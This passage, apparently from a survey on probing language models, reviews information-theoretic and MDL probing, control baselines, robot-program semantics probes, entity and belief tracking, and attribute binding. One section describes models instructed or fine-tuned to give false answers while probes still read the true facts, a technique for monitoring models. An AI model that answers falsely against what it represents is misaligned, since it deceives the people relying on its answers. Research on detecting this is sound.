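Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the whole distinction between reading a label and working it out is mistaken. They measure what a representation $R$ reveals about a label $T$ by the mutual information

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $R$ is known. Let $S$ be the text and $R$ the sequence of vectors that the model computes from it. Since processing never adds information, as noted earlier, $I(T;S)\ge I(T;R)$. If no two texts produce the same vectors, one could in principle reconstruct the text from them. Reconstruction is also a form of processing, so $I(T;R)\ge I(T;S)$, and the two quantities must be equal.

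The hidden states of any layer therefore contain exactly as much information about who has the key as the story does. An ideal probe would get the same score on every layer of every model, and that score would measure how well the text determines the label, not anything about the model. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that information is the wrong thing to compare and researchers need a precise definition of how easily a probe can extract a label.

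The argument ignores rounding, which hardly matters for a full sequence of hidden states. Rounding matters more for a memory of fixed size, which may have lost the information that a label depends on. So when a probe fails on a compressed memory, we can't tell whether the information is missing or the probe failed to extract it, an ambiguity that doesn't arise when the probe has all the hidden states.

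As a control, Pimentel and colleagues compare the vectors with a simplified version of them, $c(R)$, that reveals only which word is at each position. The gain is

$$\mathcal G = I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))$$

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" used non-linear probes to estimate how much information multilingual BERT's vectors give about grammatical labels in eleven languages. BERT's vectors gave more information than fixed word vectors about part of speech in only five of the languages. They gave more about the type of grammatical link between words in all eleven, but the gain was at most 12% of the label's uncertainty.

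The estimated gain for part of speech in Turkish was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, but a probe trained on limited examples doesn't find all the information in the vectors. Real probes therefore measure ease of extraction, even when the experimenter doesn't intend it. A follow-up, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), accounts for this by defining information relative to a learner with limited data. Processing the text can make more information available to such a learner. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found gain and selectivity to be nearly equivalent in theory and in practice, so the choice between them probably matters less than the original dispute suggests.

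### How many bits do the labels take?

One way to measure ease of extraction is to count how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This is the approach of Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. The sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels without any help from the vectors. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all $n$ labels have arrived. With $K$ possible labels, $S$ block boundaries $t_1<\dots<t_S=n$ and $p_{\theta_i}$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

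$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

For example, 1,000 yes/no labels might be sent in blocks of 100 and 900. The first block takes 100 bits. If the probe has found a simple pattern and gives each remaining label a probability of 0.9, each takes $\log_2(1/0.9)\approx0.15$ bits, and the total is about 237 bits. If it has mostly memorized the first block and gives each remaining label a probability of only 0.6, the total is about 763 bits. A probe that needed many more examples might reach the same accuracy, but it would have used more bits on the labels before that point.

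Voita and Titov repeated the control task on ELMo with a probe of two hidden layers. On the input vectors, which don't depend on context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%), but describing the random labels took 302 kilobits and describing the real ones took only 173. On the first recurrent layer, the random labels took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. They tried ten probe designs on the input vectors. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, but the description length was never shorter. A second code, which transmits the probe's weights explicitly, gave similar results.

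Description length is the more reliable measure, but it depends only on how easy a label is to extract, not on why it is easy. If most of the harmful requests in a dataset contain "step by step", a probe that detects that phrase gives a very short code for the harmfulness label. Word-pair counts would also give a short code for who has the book in the simple stories above, though counting word pairs doesn't involve tracking events.

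### Networks that have learned nothing

Another common control is to probe a network with random weights. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained recurrent networks with an untrained one. With probes trained on the full data, the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on part of speech, and 8 points behind on a finer set of grammatical categories. With probes trained on 1% of the data, the untrained network did worse than all the trained ones, and even worse than giving each word its most frequent tag.

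Probes identified neighbouring words better from the untrained network than from any trained one. Random weights mix the incoming words without losing them, so a probe with enough examples can memorize which combinations of words go with which tags. A probe may score well on a trained network for the same reason.

This baseline is also useful for meaning-dependent labels. Voita and Titov probed for semantic roles in ELMo and in a version that kept ELMo's input vectors but had random weights above them. The probes reached 81.1% accuracy on the input vectors alone, 84.4% on the random layers and 91.9% on the first trained layer. Training the layers made the roles easier to recover, but the probes reached most of that accuracy without it.

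If a probe scores higher on a trained network than on an untrained one, training made a difference, but the network might have learned grammar or a tidier way of storing the words. A high score also doesn't mean that the network needed the label. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example and was therefore useless for the task. Probes could still recover the property from some of these models.

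### Why random labels miss a record of the words

A probe can have high selectivity even when the memory contains only the words of the story. For example, the memory could be an exact transcript in a format that a probe can easily use. From sentences such as "Ana picked up the key and handed it to Ben", the probe learns during training that whoever receives the key has it, and it scores well on new stories. The experimenter then assigns a random label to each possible situation. No rule connects these labels to the words, so the probe can only memorize them and does badly on situations that weren't in its training data.

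The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the property. That conclusion is too strong for labels that depend on meaning. Unlike the real labels, random labels follow no rule that could derive them from the text, and nothing would have led the model to compute them. A probe's low score on random labels may be due to either difference.

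A better control would label the text by rules that are as simple as the real ones but that the model had no reason to learn. If the vectors were only a neutral record of the words, a probe should learn both sets of labels equally well. If it does better on the real labels, the vectors must contain something more.

### A model that writes robot programs

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, devised such a control for a small artificial language. Its programs steer a robot around a grid of eight by eight squares, some of which contain obstacles or markers. There are five instructions:

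- `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle is in the way.
- `turnRight` and `turnLeft` turn it by 90 degrees.
- `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on the robot's square.

The programs have no loops or conditions, so each instruction leads to exactly one new situation.

Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and ran each on five random grids. Each training text contains the five starting grids with their final grids, followed by the program. The probe has to recover the latent states between the first and last instruction, which never appear in the text.

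On these texts they trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch, simply to predict the next token. To test it, they gave it new pairs of starting and final grids and let it write a program. A program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids. Training went through three phases:

| Share of training | What the model wrote | Correct programs |
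|---|---|---|
| 0–50% | Repetitive programs, at one point nine `pickMarker` instructions for every task | about 10% |
| 50–75% | Increasingly varied programs | 10% to 25% |
| 75–100% | About as varied as before, but increasingly correct | 25% to 92.4% |

Jin and Rinard call these phases babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition.

As the model wrote each instruction, they recorded its hidden state, averaged over the layers. They also ran the program up to that instruction to find where the robot would be. The probes predicted three features of the situation, which they call the abstract state: the robot's position relative to its starting square, the direction it faces, and whether it faces an obstacle. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies, not the share of situations that the probe gets entirely right. Their "current state" is the situation after the instruction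 that the model is about to write, so the hidden state has to reflect the choice of that instruction as well as those before it.

At the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2% on the current state, a probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1%, and a probe with two scored 82.3%. Over the second half of training, the scores rose almost in step with the share of correct programs.

The model can't have recalled all these situations from its training texts. The programs in those texts had at least six instructions, and the texts never included the result of a shorter one, yet the probes did well on situations after one to five instructions. Some recall seems to have helped with the robot's direction, for which the linear probe's accuracy rose from 51.5% after five instructions to 59.9% after six.

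### Giving the instructions other meanings

These results don't rule out the possibility that the hidden state records only the starting grids and the instructions so far, and that the probe may have learned to run the program from them. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the same programs and hidden-state vectors but reassigned the meanings of the instructions. They ran the programs again to get a new label for each vector, then trained a new probe on those labels.

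In the version they call "flip", `turnRight` turns the robot left and `turnLeft` turns it right. In the "adversarial" version, all five instructions change: `pickMarker` turns the robot right, `putMarker` turns it left, `turnRight` moves it forward, `turnLeft` turns it right and `move` turns it left. Suppose the robot starts at $(0,0)$, facing north, with no obstacles nearby. The program "turnRight, move" then has these effects:

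| Meanings | After `turnRight` | After `move` |
|---|---|---|
| Original | at $(0,0)$, facing east | at $(1,0)$, facing east |
| Flipped | at $(0,0)$, facing west | at $(-1,0)$, facing west |
| Adversarial | at $(0,1)$, facing north | at $(0,1)$, facing west |

A probe that runs a transcript needs to learn a rule for each instruction in all three cases, and nothing in the transcript favours the original rules. But if the vector contains the robot's actual position, the original probe can use it directly, while the other two have to convert it or fall back on whatever record of the instructions there is. The scores for the current state were (in %):

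| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did better on the original meanings than on the flipped ones. During the babbling phase, the model wrote so few different programs that probes appeared to do well, and they did equally well on the flipped meanings. The gap appeared only as the model learned to write correct programs.

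Jin and Rinard also probed for later situations. For the situation two instructions ahead, the two-layer probe scored 77.3%, while someone who knew the current situation exactly and assumed that nothing would change would score 75.6%. For one instruction ahead, the probe scored 79.2%, below the 83.9% that the same assumption gives. The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage because it has to extract the current situation from the vector. Two instructions ahead, the probe's score fell to 75.6% under the flipped meanings and 65.6% under the adversarial ones. Jin and Rinard infer that the hidden states contain information about instructions the model has yet to write. That seems plausible, though the probe's lead over the simple assumption is small.

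### How much does the gap show?

The two-layer probe reaches 82.3% accuracy on the original meanings and 80.6% on the flipped ones, a gap of only 1.7 points. A probe can evidently learn to predict situations that would arise under rules the model never encountered, so the 82.3% is weak evidence by itself that the model computes where the robot is.

The size of the gap doesn't measure how much of the work the model did, so the model may have contributed more than 1.7 points. Unless obstacles interfere, the flipped path is the mirror image of the original one. A probe that finds the robot's true position and starting direction in the vector can work out the mirrored position from them. The flipped score would then be high because the vector contains the true situation. This would also explain why the gap is larger for the linear probe (5.9 points), which computes a weighted sum and so generally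 can't change the axis of reflection to match the starting direction. But a stronger probe is also better at running a transcript under any rules, which would narrow the gap too.

The adversarial gaps are larger, at 6 to 12 points, but the adversarial meanings are harder to follow. Under the original meanings, `putMarker` and `pickMarker` affect none of the three features, so a random program of ten instructions contains on average six that affect them. Under the adversarial meanings all ten do, so a probe with a transcript has to track more changes and has more chances to make an error. Jin and Rinard raised this objection themselves in a later paper.

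The flipped meanings avoid this problem, because swapping left and right makes the world no harder to follow and the marker instructions still don't change the robot's position. So the gap for the flipped meanings, though small, doesn't come from harder rules.

A more serious problem is that the text the model reads includes the final grids, which Jin and Rinard computed with the original meanings. Even a plain record of the text therefore contains information about where the original rules lead. At the end of a correct program, for example, the probe could take the robot's position from the final grid, but that grid would not help it find the position under the flipped meanings.

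In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones and fed the model the random programs instead of letting it write its own. The scores for the current state fell, partly because the model could no longer predict the coming instruction. More tellingly, the gap between the original and the flipped meanings almost vanished, to 0.4 points for the linear probe and 0.2 for the two-layer probe. Even for the state after the last instruction the model had read, which requires no guessing, the gaps were just 0.7 and 0.1 points.

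Jin and Rinard stress that the model had never seen empty final grids in training, and that the linear probe's gap still grew as the model became more skilled. The adversarial gap also remained, at 7.0 points for the linear probe on the current state and 12.5 for the two-layer one, but harder rules might explain that gap. The version of the control with equally hard rules loses most of its effect without the final grids, so the experiment is less conclusive than its main results suggest.

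### A control that allows for difficulty

The later paper, *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024), sets out the conditions under which such a gap must come from the model. It treats the real rules $M$ as a cause of the probe's accuracy. The rules affect accuracy both by shaping the model's training texts and by supplying the probe's labels. Only the first effect, which passes through the model, is of interest.

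Let $\text{acc}(A,B)$ be the probe's accuracy when the model learned from texts that follow rules $A$ and the probe's labels follow rules $B$. The ideal comparison uses a second model that grew up in a world with other rules $M'$:

$$\text{NIE}=\text{acc}(M,M)-\text{acc}(M',M)$$

NIE stands for "necessary indirect effect". It measures how much accuracy is lost when the labels stay the same but the model has learned from the wrong world. Training a second large model for each comparison would be very expensive, though. The alternative meanings require only a second probe on the first model, and give $\text{acc}(M,M)-\text{acc}(M,M')$. Jin and Rinard prove that a positive gap of this kind implies a positive effect if

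$$\text{acc}(M,M')\ge\text{acc}(M',M)\quad\text{and}\quad\text{acc}(M',M')\ge\text{acc}(M,M)$$

By the first condition, $\text{acc}(M,M')$ is at least as large as $\text{acc}(M',M)$, so subtracting it gives a measured gap no larger than the NIE. The second condition gives the same bound when the two worlds trade places. In words, the alternative rules must be no harder than the real ones. If programs are random and $M'$ only swaps what two instructions do, the two worlds differ only in the names of the instructions, and both conditions hold as equalities. The conditions are not guaranteed to hold for the adversarial meanings.

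They then repeated the robot experiment with several changes. The probes saw random programs instead of the model's own. A copy of the starting grid took the place of the final grid, so it gave nothing away about the real rules. The alternative meanings rotated `turnRight`, `turnLeft` and `move` among themselves and left the marker instructions alone. They also separated situations that can occur as final grids in the training texts, after six to ten instructions, from those after fewer or more. The approximate results at the end of training were:

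| Situations | Probe | Accuracy | Lead over the alternative meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6–10 instructions | One hidden layer | 48% | 12 points |
| After 6–10 instructions | Two hidden layers | 51% | 15 points |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 | One hidden layer | 52% | 4 points |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 | Two hidden layers | 58% | 7 points |

The linear probe's leads were smaller but also positive. These results are better evidence than those of the original experiment, because neither harder rules nor the final grids can explain the leads. Training on the texts organized the model's vectors in a way that suits the real meanings of the instructions.

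The table also shows that raw accuracy can mislead. The probes were more accurate on the situations that never occurred in training, but their lead over the alternative meanings was smaller there. Without that control, an experimenter would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned more about those situations.

Exchanging only `move` and `turnLeft` gave nearly the same results as the rotation. But when Jin and Rinard exchanged only the two turns, as in the flipped version, the lead was indistinguishable from zero. They again attribute this to the mirror image, and note that the theorem needs only one valid alternative with a positive gap. Both points are fair, but the same pattern would appear if the vectors merely made it easy to tell moves from turns and the probe computed the rest. The model would then have learned something about what the instructions mean without tracking where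 the robot is. A positive gap therefore shows that the model contributed to the probe's score, but not that its vectors encoded the robot's whole situation.

The method is also limited outside artificial languages, because it needs a world in which the same texts would describe different situations. Jin and Rinard point out that such a world is hard to describe for part of speech. It is unclear, for example, what texts would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

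Stories are more promising, but the alternative meanings have to be chosen carefully. Suppose an experimenter redefines "gave to" as "received from", so that "Ana gave the key to Ben" leaves Ana with the key. In stories with two people and one such event, the new label is always the opposite of the old one. A linear probe can match its old accuracy by reversing the sign of every weight, so the gap in accuracy would be zero even if the model had tracked the key perfectly. The alternative meanings have to lead to situations that a probe can't easily derive from the real ones, but that are just as easy to work out from the text.

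Nobody has exact rules for deriving truth or harm labels from the words, so there is nothing to reassign. Experimenters who probe for these labels have to rely mainly on word-count baselines and on test data with different wording.

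## Can a linear probe recover the state of a described situation?

A text rarely determines everything about the situation it describes, so labels for who has what and where things are must allow "undetermined" as well as "true" and "false".

### Information states

Dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics, treats the meaning of a sentence as its effect on a set of possible situations. Each situation fixes every property of every object and every relation between objects. The information state is the set of all situations consistent with the text so far. A proposition is true in an information state if it holds in all of these situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in only some.

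Suppose a world contains a chest, a key and an apple. The key is either in the chest or outside it, and the apple is in the chest, outside it or eaten, so there are six possible situations. "The only thing in the chest is the key" leaves two of them, in which the apple is either outside the chest or eaten. It's then true that the chest contains the key, false that it contains the apple, and unknown whether anybody has eaten the apple. If the next sentence is "You pick up the key", the chest becomes empty in both situations, although no sentence describes it as empty.

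### Beakers and a text game

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for information states in two small language models, BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million). Each has an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the continuation. The encoder uses the words both before and after each word, so the hidden state of an early word can reflect later events.

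Li and colleagues used two datasets, Alchemy and TextWorld. Each Alchemy text lists the contents of seven beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 2 red" and so on), then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix the liquids. TextWorld generates text adventure games in which a player walks through rooms, opens containers and picks things up. The researchers fine-tuned the models to continue such texts, then froze the encoder and trained probes on it.

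The Alchemy texts determine the contents of every beaker, so each information state contains a single situation. In TextWorld the player may not have seen every room, so some propositions are unknown. The game engine lists what is true, but not what a reader could know. The researchers therefore trained another copy of BART to list the true and false propositions, and labelled a proposition unknown when its prediction was uncertain. This makes the TextWorld labels less exact than the Alchemy ones.

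The probe has three parts:

- The proposition embedder turns a proposition into a sentence, such as "the third beaker has 2 red", runs it through the same encoder and averages the hidden states into one vector $e$.
- The localizer chooses which hidden states of the text to use and averages them into a vector $h$. For a beaker, these are the eight tokens that give its initial contents. For an object in the game, they are all its mentions.
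- The classifier compares the two vectors.

For beaker $b$, the classifier picks the volume $v$ and colour $c$ with the highest score:

$$(\hat v,\hat c)=\arg\max_{v,c}\; e_{v,c,b}\cdot(W h_b+a)$$

In TextWorld, the probe computes a score $e^\top W_k h+a_k$ for each of the labels true, false and unknown, and picks the label with the highest score. For any given proposition, both kinds of score are linear in the text's vector, so the probe is still linear.

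The choice of embedder greatly affected accuracy. Replacing the sentences with a hand-coded list of volumes and colours, which a small network converted into $e$, reduced BART's accuracy on beakers from 75.0% to 45.7%.

### Most beakers right, most situations wrong

Li and colleagues report two scores. Entity exact match is the percentage of entities, or pairs of entities, for which the probe gets every proposition right. State exact match is the percentage of texts for which it gets every proposition right. If a table cell has two numbers, the first is for BART and the second is for T5.

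| | Beakers | All seven beakers | Game entities | Whole game states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main probe | 75.0 / 75.5 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 95.2 / 96.9 | 48.7 / 53.8 |
| Pretrained but not fine-tuned | 69.3 / 74.1 | 1.1 / 4.3 | 91.1 / 94.3 | 23.2 / 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned but not pretrained | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| No change | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
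| No language model | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The "no change" baseline predicts that each entity is still in its initial state. The "no language model" baseline predicts each entity's most frequent final state without using the text.

Scores on whole states are low largely because the probe must get all seven beakers right at once. A probe that gets each beaker right with probability 0.75, independently of the others, gets all seven right in $0.75^7\approx13\%$ of texts. T5's 14.3% is close to this. BART's 7.6% is lower, so its errors must be spread over more of the texts than independent errors would be. The "no change" baseline gets 62.7% of the beakers right but never all seven, because every text changes at least one.

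The baselines are high in TextWorld because the games are so similar. The room layout never changes, and an object's most frequent final state is usually the right one, so someone could name 80.9% of the true facts without reading the text. Scoring pairs of objects also raises the baselines, since a pair such as an apple and a chest may have only one relation to get right. The probe's 95 to 97% on entities is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Whole game states are more informative, and on them the probe beats every baseline by a wide margin.

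The comparison with models without pretraining suggests that BART and T5 learned most of what the probe uses from ordinary text. On beakers, however, the main probe scores only about ten points higher than a probe on an untrained network.

### The beakers that need tracking

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) reanalyzed the Alchemy results and found that most beakers' final states can be predicted without combining the initial description with the instructions. In 62.7% of cases, the contents were the same as at the start, so they can be copied from the description. In another 24.9%, a beaker that started full ended up empty, and for many of these a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" gives the answer. The probe was 86.8% accurate on these two groups combined and 3.1% accurate on the remaining 12.4% of cases.

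The original paper's error analysis, done on BART, fits this very well. The probe made errors on 13.3% of the unchanged beakers and 44.6% of the changed ones. Every wrong prediction was either the initial contents (36.8% of errors) or an empty beaker (63.2%), and never anything else, such as the right colour with the wrong volume. In effect, the probe had learned to detect whether something had emptied the beaker, and otherwise copied the initial contents. That takes more than copying, since the probe has to link an instruction to the right beaker, but it is far from recovering the situation.

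The weak result may be partly due to the probe itself. Li and colleagues also trained a BART decoder, which is far more powerful than a linear probe, to write out the contents of all the beakers from the same hidden states. It got the whole state right for 53.5% of texts, compared with 0% with an untrained encoder. A decoder can do much of the tracking itself, as the previous section explained, but this one evidently relied on something that the trained encoder supplies. The linear probe also did better on automatically generated instructions, getting 88.2% of beakers and 35.9% of whole states right.

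### Where the state is stored, and an edit

To find out where in the text a beaker's state is stored, the researchers trained a separate probe on each token of the initial description. Probes on the tokens describing the beaker in question worked best, especially the probe on the colour word. Probes on tokens describing other beakers barely beat the "no language model" baseline of 32.4%. The researchers take this as evidence that the encoder stores each beaker's current state at its first mention. But some of the advantage must come from the text itself, because for 62.7% of the beakers the right answer is written in that first mention.

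In TextWorld, the position the probe read from mattered much less. Reading an object's state from the mentions of a randomly chosen other object lowered T5's score on whole states only from 53.8% to 50.4%, and did not lower BART's. The last mention of an object was a better source than the first (58.6% against 51.5% for T5), as one would expect if the model updates its representation during the game.

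Li and colleagues also edited the vectors to test whether the model uses the information the probe finds. They wrote two texts with the same initial description, one ending with an instruction that empties beaker 1 and the other with an instruction that empties beaker 2. They encoded both texts, then replaced the first text's vectors for the description of beaker 2 with the corresponding vectors from the second. No actual text produced this combined set of vectors. If the encoder stores each beaker's state in the vectors for its description, the combined set should represent both beakers as empty, and the decoder should stop writing instructions that drain, pour from or mix either of them.

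The edit mostly had the expected effect. After it, 57.7% of BART's instructions and 75.4% of T5's could be carried out with both beakers empty, compared with 20.4% and 37.9% with the unedited vectors of the first text. The vectors at a beaker's description therefore affect what the model writes about that beaker. But the edit tested only emptiness, the one change that the probe could detect reliably. It also replaced entire vectors, not just the part that the probe uses, so it doesn't show that the model relies on the same information as the probe.

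### What the models do with the state

Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, had the same kind of fine-tuned BART rank 100 candidate next instructions for each of 100 Alchemy texts. Some of the instructions couldn't be carried out, such as draining an empty beaker. The model's top choice could be carried out in 48% of cases, compared with about 46% for a random choice. Toshniwal concludes that the model either fails to track the beakers or doesn't use what it has tracked.

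This seems to contradict the editing experiment, in which 96.2% of BART's instructions were consistent with the beaker being empty when Li and colleagues left the first text's vectors unchanged. But that test was easier, because it checked only whether the model avoided one beaker that the last sentence had just emptied, and the model had been fine-tuned on generated texts. Toshniwal's test requires tracking the contents of every beaker that an instruction might involve. When Toshniwal trained BART to write out the beakers' contents as well as the next instruction, it chose a possible instruction 70 to 74% of the time, depending on the method. So a model of this size can learn to track the beakers' contents and use them to choose instructions, but training it only to predict the next instruction had not taught it to do so.

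Kim and Schuster designed a cleaner task. Seven boxes hold up to three objects each, and up to twelve operations put objects in, take them out or move them. No operation empties a whole box, so no single phrase reveals the answer, and the objects have everyday names such as "book" or "brain", which don't hint at their location. They asked models to complete sentences like "Box 3 contains". Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the initial description. Of the four models compared in the main test, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that guesses among the objects mentioned alongside the box. After seven operations on a box, it still named the exact contents more than a quarter of the time. Kim and Schuster suspected that training on program code explained its success, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024)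 later supported this.

### Binding people to their attributes

Using a separate probe for every possible proposition becomes impractical as the number of people, places and jobs grows. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) instead builds propositions out of parts. Each text describes two people and gives each person's country, job and favourite food, for a total of six propositions. The paper studies a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2.

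The first step is to find the words. For names, countries, jobs and foods, a simple linear probe checks the hidden state of each token in layer 20 and outputs either a particular value, such as "nurse", or nothing. The second step is to decide which person each value belongs to, a problem known as binding. Earlier work had found that the hidden states of "Greg" and "nurse" share a component if the text describes Greg as a nurse. Feng and colleagues located this component in 50 of the 5,120 dimensions, and measure how strongly two tokens $s$ and $t$ are bound by

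$$d(Z_s,Z_t)=Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t$$

Here $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ are the tokens' hidden states in layer 15, $U$ picks out the 50 dimensions and $S$ weights them. The probe assigns each value to the name with the highest $d$. Suppose there are two dimensions of equal weight, with Greg at $(1,0)$, Laura at $(0,1)$ and "nurse" at $(0.9,0.1)$. Then $d$ is 0.9 for Greg and 0.1 for Laura, so the probe outputs that Greg is a nurse. Because $d$ multiplies two hidden states, the whole procedure isn't a linear probe, though its parts are almost as simple as one.

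Tokens still grouped by person in "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", which suggests that the component reflects more than which words share a sentence. Swapping the component between two names also made the model swap their countries in its answers, while swapping randomly chosen dimensions did not. With three people in the text, $d$ did not clearly separate the second from the third, so the method is still fragile.

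Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple template sentences. They then tested the probes on the same facts rewritten as short stories, and on Spanish translations of those stories, and compared the probes' output with the model's answers to direct questions. One measure of accuracy is the share of texts with all six propositions right. The other, the Jaccard index, divides the number of correct propositions in the output by the number of different propositions in the output and the true set combined. An output with five propositions right and one wrong scores $5/7\approx0.71$.

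| Text | All six right: probe | All six right: answers | Jaccard: probe | Jaccard: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 98% | 7% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 55% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 24% | 6% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
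| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly | 9% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |

With randomly chosen dimensions in place of the binding component, the Jaccard index on templates was 0.33. Binding by coin flip would give the same score, with three propositions right and three wrong ($3/9$), so the binding step contributes a great deal. Many of the failures on stories came from the word probes rather than the binding step. In Spanish, for example, the food probe found the right foods in only 58% of texts.

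In the last four rows, the probe's output and the model's answers diverge. In three of them, the text begins with the instruction "Always answer the opposite", and the model does so, but the probe's output hardly changes. In the fourth, the researchers had fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, and the probe stays fairly accurate. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model represents the situation faithfully even when its answers are false.

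That conclusion may go too far. An instruction to answer the opposite doesn't change what the text says about Greg, so any record of the text that links words to the people they describe would give the same result, whether or not the model treats it as a description of the world. The experiment does show that the record remains when the model answers falsely, which is useful for monitoring a model. The situations are also static. Nobody moves or changes jobs, so the probe never has to combine events.

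A third test shows that the record itself can be distorted. The texts stated the gender of people in stereotypically male or female jobs, such as a chief executive who is a woman, and the researchers asked the model for that person's gender. Both the model's answers and the probe were less accurate when the text went against the stereotype, but the probe's accuracy fell much less. Bias therefore seems to enter both when the model binds words together and when it answers. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a binding component whose structure stays stable when the text is rearranged, and suggests using it to monitor cases like this one.

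### No running account of the boxes

Larger models do much better on the boxes task. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested whether two of them, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, update a representation of all seven boxes as they read. They trained linear probes on the hidden state of the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the", just before the model names an object. One set of probes predicted which box each object was in. In CodeLlama, these were right for less than 30% of the objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% for guessing. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box being asked about, and reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

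So the last hidden state contains the answer to the question but not the whole situation. The probes also couldn't recover a box's updated contents from the sentence describing the operation, so the model didn't store the situation piece by piece as it read. Once it has read the question, the model seems to gather the relevant objects from the whole text at once. It didn't work through the operations in order, layer by layer.

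The model tracks removal crudely. When the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the model marks the word "hat" as removed, which makes it less likely to name the hat for any box. This works in the original task because there is only ever one hat. Tang and colleagues wrote texts in which it should fail. In the table, "the object" is the one the model should have named, and the percentages are the share of texts in which the mark caused the model to leave it out.

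| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84 | 49 |
| Two boxes contain a pill; the text removes one of them | 56 | 27 |
| The text removes the peach, then puts it in another box | 62 | 1 |

A standard test of accuracy would have missed these errors, and a probe might miss them too. Tang and colleagues probed CodeLlama at the tokens for an object and a box number, and could read from either one whether the object had been removed from that particular box. The probe was more accurate at the box number, but erasing the information there did not change the model's answers. Erasing it at the object token made the removed object reappear in the answers. The more accurate probe had found information that was specific to the right box but that the model did not use.

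In the beaker study, BART's encoder can revise its vectors for the first beaker using everything that follows. A model that reads only from left to right can't do this, so a probe for the whole situation may fail on it even though the model would answer any single question correctly.

### What a character believes

Some labels depend on what a character knows as well as on what happened. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories like the following. Noor, a barista, fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers added a statement, either that the jug contains almond milk or that it contains oat milk, and trained linear probes for two labels: whether the statement is true and whether Noor believes it.

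The second label is hard to predict with shortcuts. Noor believes "almond" if she saw the swap and "oat" if she didn't, so neither the statement nor the sentence about seeing alone predicts the label. As with the four points in the first section, no straight line can separate the four combinations by label, so a classifier using a weighted sum of word counts can get at most three of them right, or 75%.

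In Mistral-7B, probes on many attention heads (the separate units that gather information from other tokens) recovered whether the statement was true. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing on most heads, but exceeded 80% accuracy on a group in the middle layers, a little above the 75% limit. Zhu and colleagues then pushed the outputs of such heads in the direction that a probe associated with "Noor believes it, but it is false". The model's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on questions about characters who had missed the change, and fell from 95% to 85% on questions about characters who had seen it. Pushing the outputs in a random direction had almost no effect on either accuracy.

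Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out in more detail how a larger model, Llama-3-70B, answers such questions. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, say beer and then coffee. The model gives each character, container and drink a marker for whether it came first or second. At the word for each drink, it also stores the markers of the character and container that go with that drink. When asked about a character and a container, the model uses their markers to find the marker of the right drink, and then retrieves the word.

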